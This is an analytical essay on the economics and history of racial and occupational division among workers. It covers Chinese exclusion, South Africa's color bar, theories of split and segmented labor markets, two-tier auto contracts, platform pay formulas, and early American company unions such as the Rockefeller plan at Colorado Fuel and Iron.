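In 1877 Denis Kearney and other agitators founded the Workingmen's Party of California, which demanded that the Chinese leave. The party helped write a new state constitution that forbade corporations to employ Chinese workers, but a federal court struck down the ban in 1880. Batzell (2020), in *Free Labour Capitalism Anti Slavery Origins of Chinese Exclusion*, writes that the party repeatedly fell short of its aims, could not influence national politics directly, and split over the presidential election of 1880. Batzell still argues that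 the party's brief success ensured that both national parties supported exclusion in 1882. The Chinese Exclusion Act of that year barred Chinese laborers from entering the country for ten years, and Congress did not end exclusion until 1943.

The sociologist Terry Boswell applied Bonacich's theory to this history and concluded, in Brown's summary, that exclusion resulted from the political mobilization of white workers threatened by Chinese immigration. The historian Alexander Saxton, in *The Indispensable Enemy* (1971), gave white workers a similar role but traced their hostility partly to racial politics that white settlers had brought from the East, not only to a fear of low wages. He also argued that opposition to the Chinese helped skilled tradesmen organize and lead a divided white workforce, which would make exclusion a way to build solidarity among white workers.

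Scholars disagree about how much workers elsewhere in the country shared this hostility. Andrew Gyory argued that eastern workers objected only to "imported" Chinese labor, which employers had brought over under contract, and that politicians took up full exclusion to win a few votes in very close elections. The sociologist Stanford Lyman replied that many of those votes must have belonged to white workers. He pointed out that even the resolution of the National Labor Union, an early federation of unions, did not distinguish imported workers from immigrants. Organized labor did not seek the exclusion law's repeal for the next six decades, and in 1942 California's state federation of labor was still claiming credit for the agitation.

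If Gyory is right about the East, his evidence fits Bonacich's theory rather well. Few Chinese people lived there, so eastern workers had little competition to fear, and a theory based on the price of labor predicts that they would care less.

Two strikes that Lyman mentions are harder for her to explain. Chinese workers on the transcontinental railroad struck for the same wages as white laborers, who did not join them. When Chinese shoemakers struck against employers in Chinatown, white strikebreakers took their places. In both cases the cheaper workers were trying to raise their wages, which white workers should have wanted if they objected only to low pay.

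Employers did not always push for open hiring either. The economists Martin Brown and Peter Philips studied white employers in California between 1850 and 1882. According to the University of Utah's *Papers Analyzing Issues of Race, Gender and Immigration*, they found some support for the standard prediction that competition restrains discrimination, because an employer who refuses to hire cheap workers loses business to one who does. But they also found that competitive pressure encouraged discrimination. An employer who loses customers to a rival with cheaper Chinese labor has a motive to join the campaign against Chinese workers.

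### The color bar in the South African mines

The gold mines of South Africa's Witwatersrand employed a small number of well-paid white workers and many more Black workers at much lower wages. Rules and custom, known as the color bar, reserved certain jobs for white men. *A theory of discriminatory institutions, with applications to apartheid* (Choy, 2024) quotes a manager who told an inquiry in 1907 that some Black workers could place the holes for explosives and fix up the machine as well as white men could, but "we are not allowed to let them blast".

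The companies had a financial reason to want the rule relaxed. The World Socialist Movement's *Apartheid* recounts that after a sharp fall in the price of gold, they moved to cut costs by putting Black workers into semi-skilled jobs. White miners struck in 1922 under the slogan "Workers of the world, unite and fight for a White South Africa", and the strike turned into an armed rebellion. The government used 20,000 troops, with tanks, artillery and aircraft, to put it down.

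The strike on the Rand failed, but white workers soon won protection through parliament. Unlike most Black South Africans, they could vote, and in 1924 the governing party lost office to a coalition that included the Labour Party. The Mines and Works Amendment Act of 1926 then reserved many mining jobs for white workers. In *Class conflict and colour bars in the south african gold mining industry*, Johnstone described white workers as belonging to both a subordinate class and a dominant racial group. Employers could replace them with lower-paid men, but their political rights as white citizens helped them get a law to prevent it.

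In evidence that a commission published in 1925, the government's mining engineer had predicted that companies would be unable to resist replacing expensive white men. The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whom Choy quotes, concluded that the authorities decided to keep Africans out of skilled work "precisely because they were, or soon would be, competent". This is close to what Bonacich's theory predicts. If the rule had been meant to keep incapable workers out of dangerous jobs, it would have become less urgent as their skills improved.

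The mines also offer evidence against a simpler explanation, that white workers disliked working near Black ones. Observers expected the underground workforce to become almost entirely Black if there were no color bar. Under the bar, white and Black miners kept working together in cramped, dangerous tunnels for decades. As Choy points out, the law increased the contact that people with such a dislike would have wanted to avoid.

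### When each barrier pays

Exclusion and caste, which Bonacich treated as two ways for the better-paid group to win, do not serve that group equally well. In Choy's mathematical model of the choice, a dominant group holds all the political power and wants the highest possible wage for its own workers. It can leave the labor market open or reserve a share *R* of all tasks for itself. Reserving every task amounts to removing the other group from the economy, which Choy equates with ethnic cleansing or genocide.

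The other group's workers lower the dominant group's wage by competing with its members for the use of land and machinery. But they also raise it by doing work that makes the dominant group's labor more productive, as a helper does for a craftsman. This second effect is strongest when the two groups do different parts of the same job. Choy's example is the riveting teams of Alabama's steel industry in the 1950s. Each team needed a heater, a catcher, a riveter and a bucker, and the four jobs took similar skill. The bucker was always Black and the other three were always white. Employers could have formed all-white and all-Black teams, but then Black and white workers would have been rivals.

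A simple version of the model gives a rough idea of the dominant group's wage, shown in the table as a multiple of the open-market wage. This version assumes that the two groups are equally large and that the reserved tasks always earn a share *R* of the total wage bill (an elasticity of substitution of 1 between reserved and unreserved tasks). In the middle column, output depends on labor alone. In the last column, the amount of land is fixed and output grows with the square root of labor.

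| Share of tasks reserved | Dominant wage, labor only | Dominant wage, labor and fixed land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less (same as an open market) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 78% | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100% (exclusion) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

When labor is the only input, the dominant group does best by reserving about 78 percent of tasks for itself. The oppressed group, crowded into the remaining 22 percent, earns 0.37, and total output falls by about 15 percent because too many people are doing too few kinds of work. Excluding the oppressed group gains the dominant group nothing, since there is no land to take over. When production also uses a fixed supply of land, exclusion earns the dominant group more than an open market does, but less than reserving 90 percent of tasks.

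Exclusion becomes the best choice when the two groups' work is so similar that neither makes the other much more productive. It is also best when extra labor lowers the total paid to all workers, which Choy thinks is more likely where land is the main resource. If a barrier costs something to maintain, an open market can be best when labor is scarce, because there is less competition to suppress.

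In the model, a secure caste barrier can also give better-paid workers a reason to welcome more of the people they would otherwise want to keep out. If the oppressed group doubles in size, the open-market wage in the last column falls from 1.00 to 0.82, but with 90 percent of tasks reserved, the dominant group's wage rises from 1.50 to 1.55.

Choy finds this pattern in South Africa. After the National Party won the 1948 election, one faction proposed "total apartheid", which would have expelled Black people from the cities, the best farmland and the main mining areas. The larger faction preferred *baasskap*, or "boss-ship", which kept Black workers in the white economy but in inferior jobs. The larger faction's program mostly prevailed.

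Choy also links the end of job reservation to labor scarcity. In the 1920s and 1930s, many poor, unskilled white people competed directly with Black migrants to the cities. By 1970, 96 percent of white people had at least eight years of schooling, and employers were short of skilled workers. The government removed most reservations outside mining by 1984 and most in mining by 1988, while white voters still controlled the state. The timing fits the model, but Black workers' strikes and pressure from abroad also grew during those years, and the model does not separate their effects from those of scarcity.

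Under the model, exclusion in California should have helped the workers who demanded it if Chinese labor mostly competed with theirs, but could have hurt them if it complemented theirs. *The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 and American Labor Markets*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts estimates for the Chinese and white workforces relative to 1880. The Chinese figure fell by about 80 percent by 1900. The white figure fell by about 40 percent by 1920, though one would expect it to rise if white workers had simply moved into the vacant jobs. However, the white estimates had swung even more widely before 1880, so the later fall is not strong evidence of harm.

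### Raising the cheaper group's price

Better-paid workers' third option is to raise the cost of cheaper labor, either by organizing the cheaper workers into the same union or by pressing the government for minimum standards that apply to everyone. An employer then saves nothing by replacing one group with the other. Bonacich thought this was the only lasting solution. A barrier preserves the difference in labor costs, so cheaper workers can undercut better-paid ones whenever the barrier weakens.

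She also tried to explain why workers so seldom choose it. In work from 1979 that Whitney quotes, she rejected the idea that better-paid workers were merely deluded or bought off. A barrier gives them immediate relief, while organizing poor and often temporary workers is slow and may fail. The sacrifices come before any gains, and employers can keep finding new sources of cheap labor in the meantime.

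Equal pay can also shut out the cheaper workers. An employer who hired them only because they were cheap may stop once their wages are the same as other workers'. For example, South Africa's minimum wage law of 1925 set high minimums in historically white occupations, and Choy counts it among the laws that effectively kept Black workers out of them. An equal-pay campaign is an act of solidarity only if the cheaper workers also keep their jobs, for instance because the union protects them from dismissal or admits them to training.

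Bonacich's main example of the third response was the United States. In *Advanced capitalism and black-white race relations in the United States* (1976), Bonacich asked why Black workers' unemployment had become unusually high in the 1930s and stayed high from the mid-1950s. Between the First World War and the New Deal, employers had used Black workers to undermine white workers and their unions, as in the steel strike of 1919. Unions often responded by putting up barriers against Black workers and confining them to unskilled jobs. The New Deal's labor laws of the 1930s protected unions and outlawed undercutting. Black and white workers then had less to fear from each other and were able to form a coalition.

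The coalition also made labor more expensive. Bonacich argued that in the long run employers looked for cheaper workers overseas, used legally unprotected workers at home, or automated. All three hurt Black industrial workers disproportionately and left some of them permanently unemployed. Winning equal terms thus moved the competition elsewhere. Given her dates, the three causes were probably not equally important at first, since American companies moved relatively little manufacturing to low-wage countries before the 1960s. Automation and unprotected labor at home would have to explain most of the change in the 1950s.

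The sociologist William Julius Wilson thought the theory explained American race relations well during the industrial period but not afterward, when he believed class had become more important than race. A critic in the socialist magazine Against the Current objected in 1988 to Wilson's use of different theories for different periods. But a theory about large differences in the price of labor should stop applying when those differences disappear. A more serious objection is that they may not have disappeared, since Bonacich's own account of unprotected workers and factories abroad implies that employers had found new ones.

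### Who made the cheaper workers cheap?

Bonacich's 1972 theory explains what follows from a difference in the price of labor, but critics object that it takes that difference, the most important fact, as given. Her explanation by 1979 was that economic development raises the price of local labor, because productivity grows, workers organize and governments begin to provide welfare, while imperialism keeps other countries poor and leaves many people there looking for work. Migration, and the middlemen who supply migrants to employers, then bring the two groups into the same market.

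This answers the complaint that she ignored the origins of the gap, but she still presents employers mainly as buyers of labor that is already cheap. In South Africa the state helped to create the supply. According to a 1942 history that Choy quotes, it levied some taxes "with the definite object of forcing Natives to work for Europeans". Other laws stopped Black farmers from renting white-owned land, which left many with little choice but to work for wages on commercial farms. The Black workers whom white miners feared as competitors were cheap partly because the government had taken away their alternatives, to the benefit of white employers.

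Employers can also change which workers compete with each other. Boswell and Brueggemann, in *Labor market segmentation and the cultural division of labor*, examined copper mining in Arizona between 1880 and 1920. Mechanization made most of the traditional craft miners' skills unnecessary and left only a few jobs that required new skills. Companies and workers then fought over hiring and control of the work, which divided the labor market and left recent immigrants doing most of the low-skilled jobs. Competition between ethnic groups contributed to this division, but the companies' mechanization had changed the jobs they were competing for.

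A barrier can create a pay gap as well as respond to one. In Choy's model, all tasks require the same skill and everyone earns the same wage in an open market, so job reservation causes the whole difference in pay. In a real labor market, a color bar that pushes Black workers into a few crowded jobs will lower their wages further, and those low wages will then seem to justify the bar. A pay gap that historians observe after the barrier went up is therefore weak evidence that a gap of the same size caused the barrier.

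Whitney also objected that the theory excuses both workers and employers. If better-paid workers discriminate only to protect their wages, they practice racial discrimination without holding racist beliefs, and employers look almost liberal. The white strikebreakers who replaced Chinese shoemakers support the criticism about workers, since protecting wages does not explain their conduct. As for employers, Bonacich wrote in 1980 that there were two types of racial and national oppression, "one stemming from capital, and the other from labor". That is more believable than blaming white workers alone, but it brings her closer to the theories she had set out to oppose.

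Scholars also argued for a long time about the role of employers in apartheid. Liberals held that job reservation raised labor costs, so business had reason to oppose it. Radicals replied that the system kept Black wages low and profits high. Choy's model partly supports the radicals. Reserving jobs makes white labor more expensive but Black labor cheaper, and the effects nearly cancel out if the two groups' tasks are strongly complementary. Employers might then fight the color bar when it stopped them from cutting costs, as the mining companies did in 1922, but still have little reason to attack the whole system. The historian Leonard Thompson, whom Choy quotes, found that before the late 1970s "no powerful economic interest was fundamentally opposed to apartheid".

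## The claim that employers profit by dividing workers

In the 1970s, a group of radical American economists argued that employers profit from divisions of race, sex and rank because divided workers bargain badly. Unlike Bonacich, they thought these divisions usually hurt even the better-paid workers.

### From a common workforce to a divided one

Reich and colleagues gave the name labor market segmentation to the historical process that splits a labor market into separate parts, each with its own working conditions and rules. They described four divisions in the United States of the early 1970s:

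- **Primary and secondary jobs.** Primary jobs had fairly high wages, stable employment and a ladder of promotion. Secondary jobs had low wages, high turnover and few chances to rise, and they went mainly to minority workers, women and young people.
- **Two kinds of primary job.** "Subordinate" jobs in factories and offices were routine and rewarded obedience to rules. "Independent" jobs rewarded initiative and problem-solving.
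- **Race.** Prejudice and hiring practices marked certain jobs in every part of the market as Black or white.
- **Sex.** Employers generally kept some jobs for men and others for women, and the women's jobs usually paid less.

According to their history, nineteenth-century factories made workers more alike. Machines eliminated many crafts, and large plants brought semiskilled workers together under the same conditions. Strikes spread through the railroads, steel and coal, and disputes over wages often grew into wider ones. From about 1890, the large corporations that came to dominate the economy tried to break up this common experience.

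Reich and colleagues cited evidence that employers divided workers deliberately. Employers set rival nationalities against each other, imported Black strikebreakers, and turned some jobs into "female jobs" to make them harder to unionize. The National Civic Federation, a group dominated by large corporations, worked with the craft unions of the American Federation of Labor against more militant industrial unions. Ford made credit and schooling for workers' children depend on staying with the company. The steel industry introduced a system of graded jobs soon after U.S. Steel was formed, and employers began to require educational credentials that separated office workers from factory workers.

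Some of these practices are better evidence of intent than others. A company that sends spies to spread fear between two nationalities is plainly trying to divide them. A promotion ladder may also divide workers, but it gives trained people a reason to stay, which an employer would want anyway. Unions also helped build the ladders. They demanded promotion by seniority to protect workers from supervisors' favoritism, then helped run the system.

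The economist Glen Cain (1975), in *The Challenge of Dual and Radical Theories of the Labor Market*, complained that "primary" and "secondary" were only labels, because nobody had given a rule for sorting jobs into one or the other. He suggested two tests. If there were two markets, a ranking of all jobs by pay, conditions and stability should show two clusters with few jobs between them, and workers should rarely move from one cluster to the other, even over many years. These are fair tests of a theory of separate markets, but employers could profit from dividing workers even if jobs ranged smoothly from bad to good.

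### When both groups lose

Roemer supplied the bargaining argument in his 1979 model, in which friction between white and Black workers can leave both groups worse off.

Suppose a plant employs 50 A workers and 50 B workers who are equally productive. If they stand together, they win a wage of 10 each, which costs the employer 1,000. If the employer pays A workers more than B workers and the two groups stop supporting each other, A workers get 9 and B workers get 7. The employer now pays 800 in total. Each A worker earns 2 more than each B worker but 1 less than in a united workforce.

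Division could also have other results:

| Outcome | A wage | B wage | Cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United workforce | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Both groups lose | 9 | 7 | 800 |
| A workers and the employer gain | 11 | 6 | 850 |
| A workers gain, the employer loses | 12 | 9 | 1,050 |

The bottom row is what we would expect from a successful barrier under Bonacich's theory. The economist Gary Becker reached a similar result through different reasoning. In his main model, published in 1957, white employers prefer not to associate with Black workers and give up some profit to avoid it, while white workers gain. A workers earn more than B workers in all three divided plants, so a pay gap alone does not show who gains from it.

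A workers may defend the gap even when it costs them money. If closing the gap only spread the same 800 in wages evenly, everyone would get 8, and A workers would lose 1. They gain only if equal pay also brings unity and a wage of 10. An A worker who cares only about pay should support equality if the chance of unity is better than even.

Albert and Hahnel explain in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that favoritism can weaken unity among both favored and unfavored workers. The group that gets less blames the other for accepting an unfair advantage, and the favored group cannot easily form open, supportive relations with people at whose expense it benefits. Albert and Hahnel think this would happen even in a workforce with no differences of race, sex or skill, so an employer could profit by inventing ranks that served no other purpose. They leave open whether the favored group gains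 on balance, because its premium may be larger or smaller than what it loses through weaker bargaining. They also note that the strategy pays only if some of today's workers stay, because the employer gives up some profit now to weaken its workers later.

### Comparing American cities

Reich (1974), in *The Economics of Racism*, compared the 48 largest metropolitan areas in the 1960 census to find out who gained from racism. For each area he divided the median income of Black families by that of white families, and treated a lower ratio as a sign of more racism. He measured inequality among white families by the share of white income that went to the richest 1 percent and by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all families have the same income, to 1, when one family has all of it. If racism enriched employers at white workers' expense, white incomes should be more unequal where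 the ratio was lower. Reich thought Becker's theory implied the opposite.

White incomes were more unequal where the ratio was lower. The pattern remained after Reich adjusted for each area's industries and occupations, region, average income and Black share of the population, and it held outside the South. A 1 percent rise in the ratio went with a fall of 0.2 percent in the Gini coefficient and about 0.5 percent in the top 1 percent's share. These are modest effects. If the ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.66, a Gini coefficient of 0.350 would fall to about 0.343.

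Where the ratio was lower, middle-income white families had a smaller share of white income, but the poorest white families' share was about the same. Unions were also weaker in these areas, and young white men's schooling was more unequal. Reich had expected both, because he thought racial hostility held back unions and kept poor white and Black parents from campaigning together for better schools.

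These results have a serious weakness because a low ratio may partly reflect class inequality itself. Suppose that in each of two cities, 60 percent of white families have a professional's income, while the other white families and most Black families have a laborer's income of 50. Professionals earn 60 in the first city and 100 in the second. The ratio of Black to white median income is then 0.83 in the first city and 0.50 in the second, and white incomes are more unequal in the second. Reich's pattern appears even though each group holds the same mix of jobs in both cities.

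In a later survey, *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination*, Cain (1984) also objected that Becker's theory does not make the single prediction that Reich was testing. In that theory, the pay gap can widen because employers come to prefer white workers more strongly, which raises white wages and lowers profits, or because they come to dislike Black workers more, which lowers Black wages and raises profits. Cain also criticized Reich's use of family incomes in place of wages and profits, since the incomes of the richest 1 percent include rent, interest and the returns on inherited wealth. Reich did not adjust for differences in education or experience between Black and white workers either.

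Reich also compared profit rates across industries, which partly answers the complaint about profits. He estimated that an industry's profit rate was 20.5 percent, minus 14 times the ratio of Black to white income, minus 21.7 times the nonwhite share of its workers. With a nonwhite share of 10 percent, the formula gives a profit rate of 9.9 percent if the income ratio is 0.6 and 8.5 percent if it is 0.7. Among industries with the same nonwhite share, the more unequal ones were more profitable. But industries with more nonwhite workers were less profitable, possibly because discrimination kept these workers out of the most profitable ones. If so, the formula partly reflects where nonwhite workers could find jobs rather than how division affected workers' bargaining.

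### Studies that disagree

*Race, Class, and Labor Markets*, by the sociologist Philip Cohen (2001), reviewed the research that followed. Szymanski, using the 1970 census, also found more inequality among white men where minority populations were larger. But Villemez could not reproduce Reich's and Szymanski's results with a different measure of racial inequality. Villemez also found that more white people had high earnings, and fewer had low earnings, in areas with larger Black populations. Beck studied the whole country from the late 1940s to 1975 and did not find the pattern either. Tienda and Lii, using the 1980 census, concluded that only college-educated white men gained from the presence of minorities.

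Cohen then ran a larger test with the 1990 census, covering about 2.3 million full-time workers in 261 metropolitan areas. He used the Black share of an area's population instead of the income ratio, because it is less closely tied to class inequality and earlier studies had linked it to both racist attitudes and racial pay gaps. He counted people as working class by occupation, leaving out supervisors, teachers and police officers, among others. His estimates imply that men's weekly pay differs roughly as follows in an area where the Black share is 10 percentage points higher than in an otherwise similar area.

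| Men | Difference in weekly pay |
|---|---|
| White, not working class | +2.7% |
| White, working class | +1.8% |
| Black, not working class | −3.8% |
| Black, working class | −3.1% |

White working-class men earned more where the Black population was larger. They also fell further behind other white men, but their lead over Black men grew much more. Cohen estimates that in an area that was 35 percent Black, they earned more than Black men in higher occupations. White working-class women also earned more in such areas, and did not fall behind white men in higher occupations.

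These figures look most like the third row of the earlier table, in which A workers and the employer both gain. Reich was right about growing inequality among white men, but white workers' pay was higher, not lower. However, Cohen's "not working class" group includes many salaried employees, so its gains don't measure profits.

The estimated gain for white working-class men also depends on Cohen's adjustments for region, city size, unemployment, industry and other features of each area. Without them, his estimate was slightly negative, at about −0.7 percent for each 10 points. The adjustment for region is the most debatable. Wages were lower in the South, where Black populations were larger. If racial division helped keep Southern unions weak and wages low, as Reich's theory implies, adjusting for region removes some of the harm the theory predicts.

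### Why the comparisons cannot settle the cause

These city studies all compare places that differ in many ways, and people can move between them. If Black families moved to cities where white workers already earned well, high white wages would help explain a large Black population instead of the reverse. Beck's study of one country over time avoids this problem, but many other things changed between the 1940s and 1975.

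A deeper difficulty is that Roemer compared a divided workforce with a united one, but no large American city in 1960 or 1990 had a workforce without racial division. White workers might earn more in one divided city than in another and still earn less than they would in a united workforce. Cohen therefore concluded that white workers might gain by uniting with Black workers, but would risk their racial advantage.

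They may also value that advantage for its own sake. In *The Matter of White Racism as Self-Sabotage*, Darity and McMillon (2025) argue against the view that elites trick white workers into racism that harms them. In one of their formulas, a white person's well-being is his own consumption plus a weight, *a*, times his lead over Black people. If wages stand in for consumption in the earlier example, an A worker's well-being is 10 in a united workforce and 9 + 2*a* in a divided one. He prefers division if *a* is greater than one half, even though he earns less.

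Darity and McMillon also dispute that poor white people always paid a material price. Reich had argued that racial hostility cost them public services, especially good schools. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools to avoid desegregating them, but publicly funded vouchers paid for needy white children to attend private academies, so the county's Black taxpayers helped pay for schools that would not admit their children.

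The argument about status is harder to assess because Darity and McMillon know of no study that has measured how much white Americans value their relative position. Until someone measures it, one can explain any refusal to unite after the fact by assuming a large enough *a*.

### Would competition close the gap?

Orthodox economists had a more basic objection. In the example, B workers do the same work as A workers for 7 instead of 9. A firm that hired only B workers could undercut its rivals and expand, until competition for B workers pushed up their wages. Cain applied this reasoning to Becker's theory and found that the least prejudiced employers would eventually take over the market. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that the theory predicted "the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

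Becker disagreed, pointing out that discrimination sometimes flourished in competitive economies. He thought firms could not always expand without raising their costs, for example because good managers are scarce. Other economists concluded that the remaining gaps mostly had causes other than discrimination in the labor market. *Discrimination and Monopsony Power* (Stelzner and Bahn, 2020) quotes James Heckman's 1998 judgment that most of the gap between Black and white earnings in the 1990s came from the skills workers brought to the market. Even if he was right, that does not show how much discrimination in schools and housing affected those skills.

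In Roemer's model, market forces cannot undo the unequal bargain. A firm that hires only B workers, or treats everyone alike, no longer has a divided workforce. If its 100 workers bargain together and win 10 each, it pays 1,000 while its rivals pay 800, which puts it at a disadvantage.

This answer depends on how hard the united workers can bargain when other employers pay less. Suppose the all-B firm offers 7.50. Its wage bill is 750, lower than its rivals' 800, and its workers earn more than the 7 they could get elsewhere. Any wage between 7 and 8 leaves both the firm and its workers better off than in the divided plant. The division survives only if the workers, once hired, can use their unity to push the wage above 8. Skilled workers who are hard to replace might manage this, but workers the firm can replace the next morning probably could not.

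Reich's own explanation was more vulnerable to the orthodox objection that competition would end discrimination. Reich conceded that an individual employer might gain by hiring more Black workers, although employers as a class would lose if racism ended. Each employer would then have a reason to act against the interests of the class, which is Olson's free-rider problem on the employers' side. Mason's *The divide-and-conquer and employer/employee models of discrimination* (1992) showed that Reich's formal model was mathematically the same as Arrow's version of Becker's theory if employers care about both total profits and the racial mix of their workers. Reich's model therefore added nothing new to explain why competition would fail to end discrimination.

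In Albert and Hahnel's account, an employer who divides its own workers keeps the savings, so there is no free-rider problem, and competition pushes firms to adopt the practice. Stelzner and Bahn's model includes collective action and also what workers lose by changing jobs. If those losses are large, a rival's better offer does less to raise a worker's pay. Cain doubted that many employers had this kind of power, since most people lived in large towns and could drive to another job. But even in a town with many employers, a worker could lose his seniority by leaving, and a Ford worker could lose his credit and his children's schooling.

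### Two-tier contracts

Employers can also divide workers by hiring date. A two-tier contract pays new workers less than existing ones for the same job. In 2007, the United Auto Workers (UAW) agreed that Detroit's three big carmakers could pay many new hires about $14 an hour, roughly half the existing rate. New hires also got no traditional pension or retiree health insurance.

The workers who vote on such a contract keep their own pay, and the future hires who will earn less cannot vote. This makes it an easy concession for a union under pressure, as the UAW was in 2007. But the lower tier grows as older workers retire. If new hires earn half the old rate, the employer saves 5 percent of its wage bill when they make up a tenth of the workforce, and 30 percent when they make up six-tenths and have most of the votes.

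By 2023, new assembly workers could reach the top rate after eight years, but temporary workers and employees at some parts plants were on lower scales. The UAW made ending the tiers a central demand when it struck selected plants at General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, for about six weeks that fall. The new contracts raised general pay by 25 percent over four and a half years, cut the time needed to reach the top rate to three years and moved some parts workers onto the main scale. They did not restore traditional pensions for people hired since 2007.

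The pay gap gave the union a cause to organize around, the opposite of what one would expect from Roemer's model. One likely reason is that both tiers belonged to the same union, and many lower-paid workers expected to reach the top rate. Black workers excluded from better-paid jobs by a color bar had no such prospect. Still, the strike did not end the conflict between the tiers. Only about 55 percent of voting members at General Motors approved the contract, and many of its opponents were long-serving workers who thought it did too little for them.

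### Pay without a common rate

Workers in a two-tier plant know both rates, but on some ride-hailing and delivery platforms, software sets the pay for each job, and a worker may have no published rate to compare it with. Uber used to pay its American drivers by the mile and the minute. In 2022 it began replacing this in many cities with "upfront fares", a sum the driver sees before accepting a trip.

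*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, uses the term for paying people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, with formulas that draw on detailed data and keep changing. The drivers she studied often could not predict or explain what they would earn. Uber has denied that it tailors fares to individual drivers. Even if Uber would offer every driver the same sum for the same trip, drivers who compare a week's earnings cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from the formula, the hours they worked or luck.

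Individually set pay can weaken solidarity without making anyone resent a favored group. A hundred workers who all earn 10 can strike for 11, and each knows how much they would gain. If their pay varies from job to job, they have no common figure to demand, and a cut may be hard to notice. This can happen without the employer intending it. A platform, for example, has an ordinary business reason to offer more for trips that few drivers want.

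Workers can try to reconstruct the missing rate by pooling their records. In 2020, after the American company Shipt introduced a new pay formula, its grocery delivery workers did this with help from Dan Calacci, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Average pay had hardly changed, but about 40 percent of the workers who contributed records were earning less. The others were earning about the same or more, so they had little reason of their own to protest.

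## Company unions as a means of control and as a voice for workers

The Shipt workers had to build their own way to share information with each other. In the early twentieth century, many American employers provided one by setting up committees of elected workers who met managers to discuss grievances, safety and occasionally pay. Employers called these committees employee representation plans or works councils, while trade unionists used "company union" as an insulting name for them.

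An employer with a company union does not have to pay some workers more than others. Critics said that company unions instead kept workers from acting together by giving them spokesmen who could not call a strike and had no ties to workers at other firms. But the meetings also regularly brought together people from different departments at the company's expense, and some of them used the meetings in ways their employer had not planned.

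### The Rockefeller plan

In September 1913, coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike, demanding among other things that the companies recognize the United Mine Workers. The companies evicted the miners from company houses, so they moved into tents. On April 20, 1914, state militiamen attacked the tent colony at Ludlow and set it on fire. About twenty people died, eleven of them children.

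John D. Rockefeller Jr. was the largest stockholder in Colorado Fuel and Iron, the largest company in the dispute. He asked W. L. Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labor minister who later became prime minister, for a plan to prevent another such strike. Selekman and Van Kleeck (1924) report in *Employes' Representation in Coal Mines* that Rockefeller thought the most important problem in industrial relations was the loss of personal contact between managers and workers. The company had some 12,000 employees and could not restore that contact directly, so the two sides would deal with each other through representatives. The plan began in the mines in October 1915. The company extended it to its steel works at Pueblo in May 1916, although the workers there had not struck or asked for one.

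Ben Selekman printed the steel works' rules in full in a study for the Russell Sage Foundation (1924). Wage earners with three months' service could vote, by secret ballot, but foremen and salaried staff could not. Each division of the works elected one representative from among its own workers for every 150 employees. Under revised rules adopted in 1921, only U.S. citizens aged 21 or over could stand for election, which ruled out many immigrants. Representatives could raise any matter of employment, working conditions or living conditions. They met managers at least every four months, with the company's president or his deputy in the chair. Four joint committees, each with six members from each side, dealt with disputes, safety, health and housing, and recreation.

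The company paid the representatives' expenses and the wages they lost by attending. It promised not to discriminate against union members, and a representative who thought managers had punished him for his work could appeal to a state commission. A worker with a grievance took it through these steps:

| Step | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The foreman or superintendent |
| 2 | The president's industrial representative, a company official |
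| 3 | The manager, the general manager and the president, in turn |
| 4 | The joint committee on disputes, by majority vote |
| 5 | An umpire, if a majority of that committee agreed to have one |
| 6 | Arbitrators, if both sides agreed; otherwise a state commission investigated |

At every step, the worker could win a binding decision only if someone on the company's side consented. The joint committee had six members from each side, so the workers needed at least one manager's vote to win a case or even to bring in an umpire. Managers also needed a worker's vote to win in the committee, but a deadlock did them little harm because the disputed decision had already taken effect.

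A union that reaches a deadlock can call a strike. The representatives at Pueblo had no dues, strike fund or outside officials to help them, and their plan covered only one company. These limits mattered most for pay. The company had promised only to match its competitors' wages, which in practice meant U.S. Steel's. When U.S. Steel changed its rates, managers at Pueblo wrote to ask for the details, drew up a new schedule and showed it to the representatives, who usually approved it. In February 1920, three representatives traveled east with the general manager to see what other mills paid. Workers later described this as the only time they had any real part in setting wages.

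### What the workers made of it

The representatives did win some concessions. In the fall of 1918 the company offered the "basic" eight-hour day that U.S. Steel had just adopted. Men would still work twelve-hour shifts but would earn time and a half after eight hours, or fourteen hours' pay per shift. The mechanics' representatives asked for actual eight-hour shifts. When management agreed, the other departments asked for the same, and Pueblo became the first steel works to adopt the eight-hour day throughout. U.S. Steel took another five years to give up the twelve-hour shift. Workers at Pueblo also gained the right to have suspensions and dismissals reviewed, and by 1919 the company was paying reinstated men for lost time.

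In the coal camps, Selekman and Van Kleeck found better housing and schools, and the company no longer forced miners to buy from its stores. However, managers had initiated most of these improvements. The investigators also found many complaints that no one had taken to a representative or a senior manager. The representatives worked in the mines and did not feel free to oppose their employer. Miners had once suggested a full-time representative whom they would pay themselves. The company accepted the idea, but the miners then voted it down, partly because a senior manager had campaigned for it.

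In September 1919 the American Federation of Labor's unions called a national steel strike. The company believed its men at Pueblo were satisfied, so it had not opposed union organizing there. Many of the most active organizers were representatives under the plan, and all but a few hundred of the 6,500 employees walked out. The strikers already had the eight-hour day that steelworkers elsewhere badly wanted. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, they struck mainly to help steelworkers win a voice in setting pay for the whole industry, which no committee in Pueblo could give them. They had also seen the company sign a union agreement with its railway workers in 1918, after a short strike.

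The steelworkers lost, and the company kept its plan. The representatives thought managers became more cooperative afterwards, and company officials thought the same of the representatives.

### From a few firms to two million workers

*The Company Union Movement, 1900-1937* (Nelson, 1982) traces the first important company union to Filene's, a Boston department store, at the turn of the century. Few other firms followed until the First World War, when federal agencies trying to prevent strikes ordered employers to set up more than 150 company union plans. Between 1919 and 1924, the number of workers covered rose from 391,000 to 1,177,037, while the number of companies with plans rose from 122 to 240 by 1922 and then fell to 212. The average company with a plan covered about 5,550 workers in 1924, up from 3,200 in 1919. Small firms had dropped out or never joined, while some very large ones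 had made company unions part of their personnel policy.

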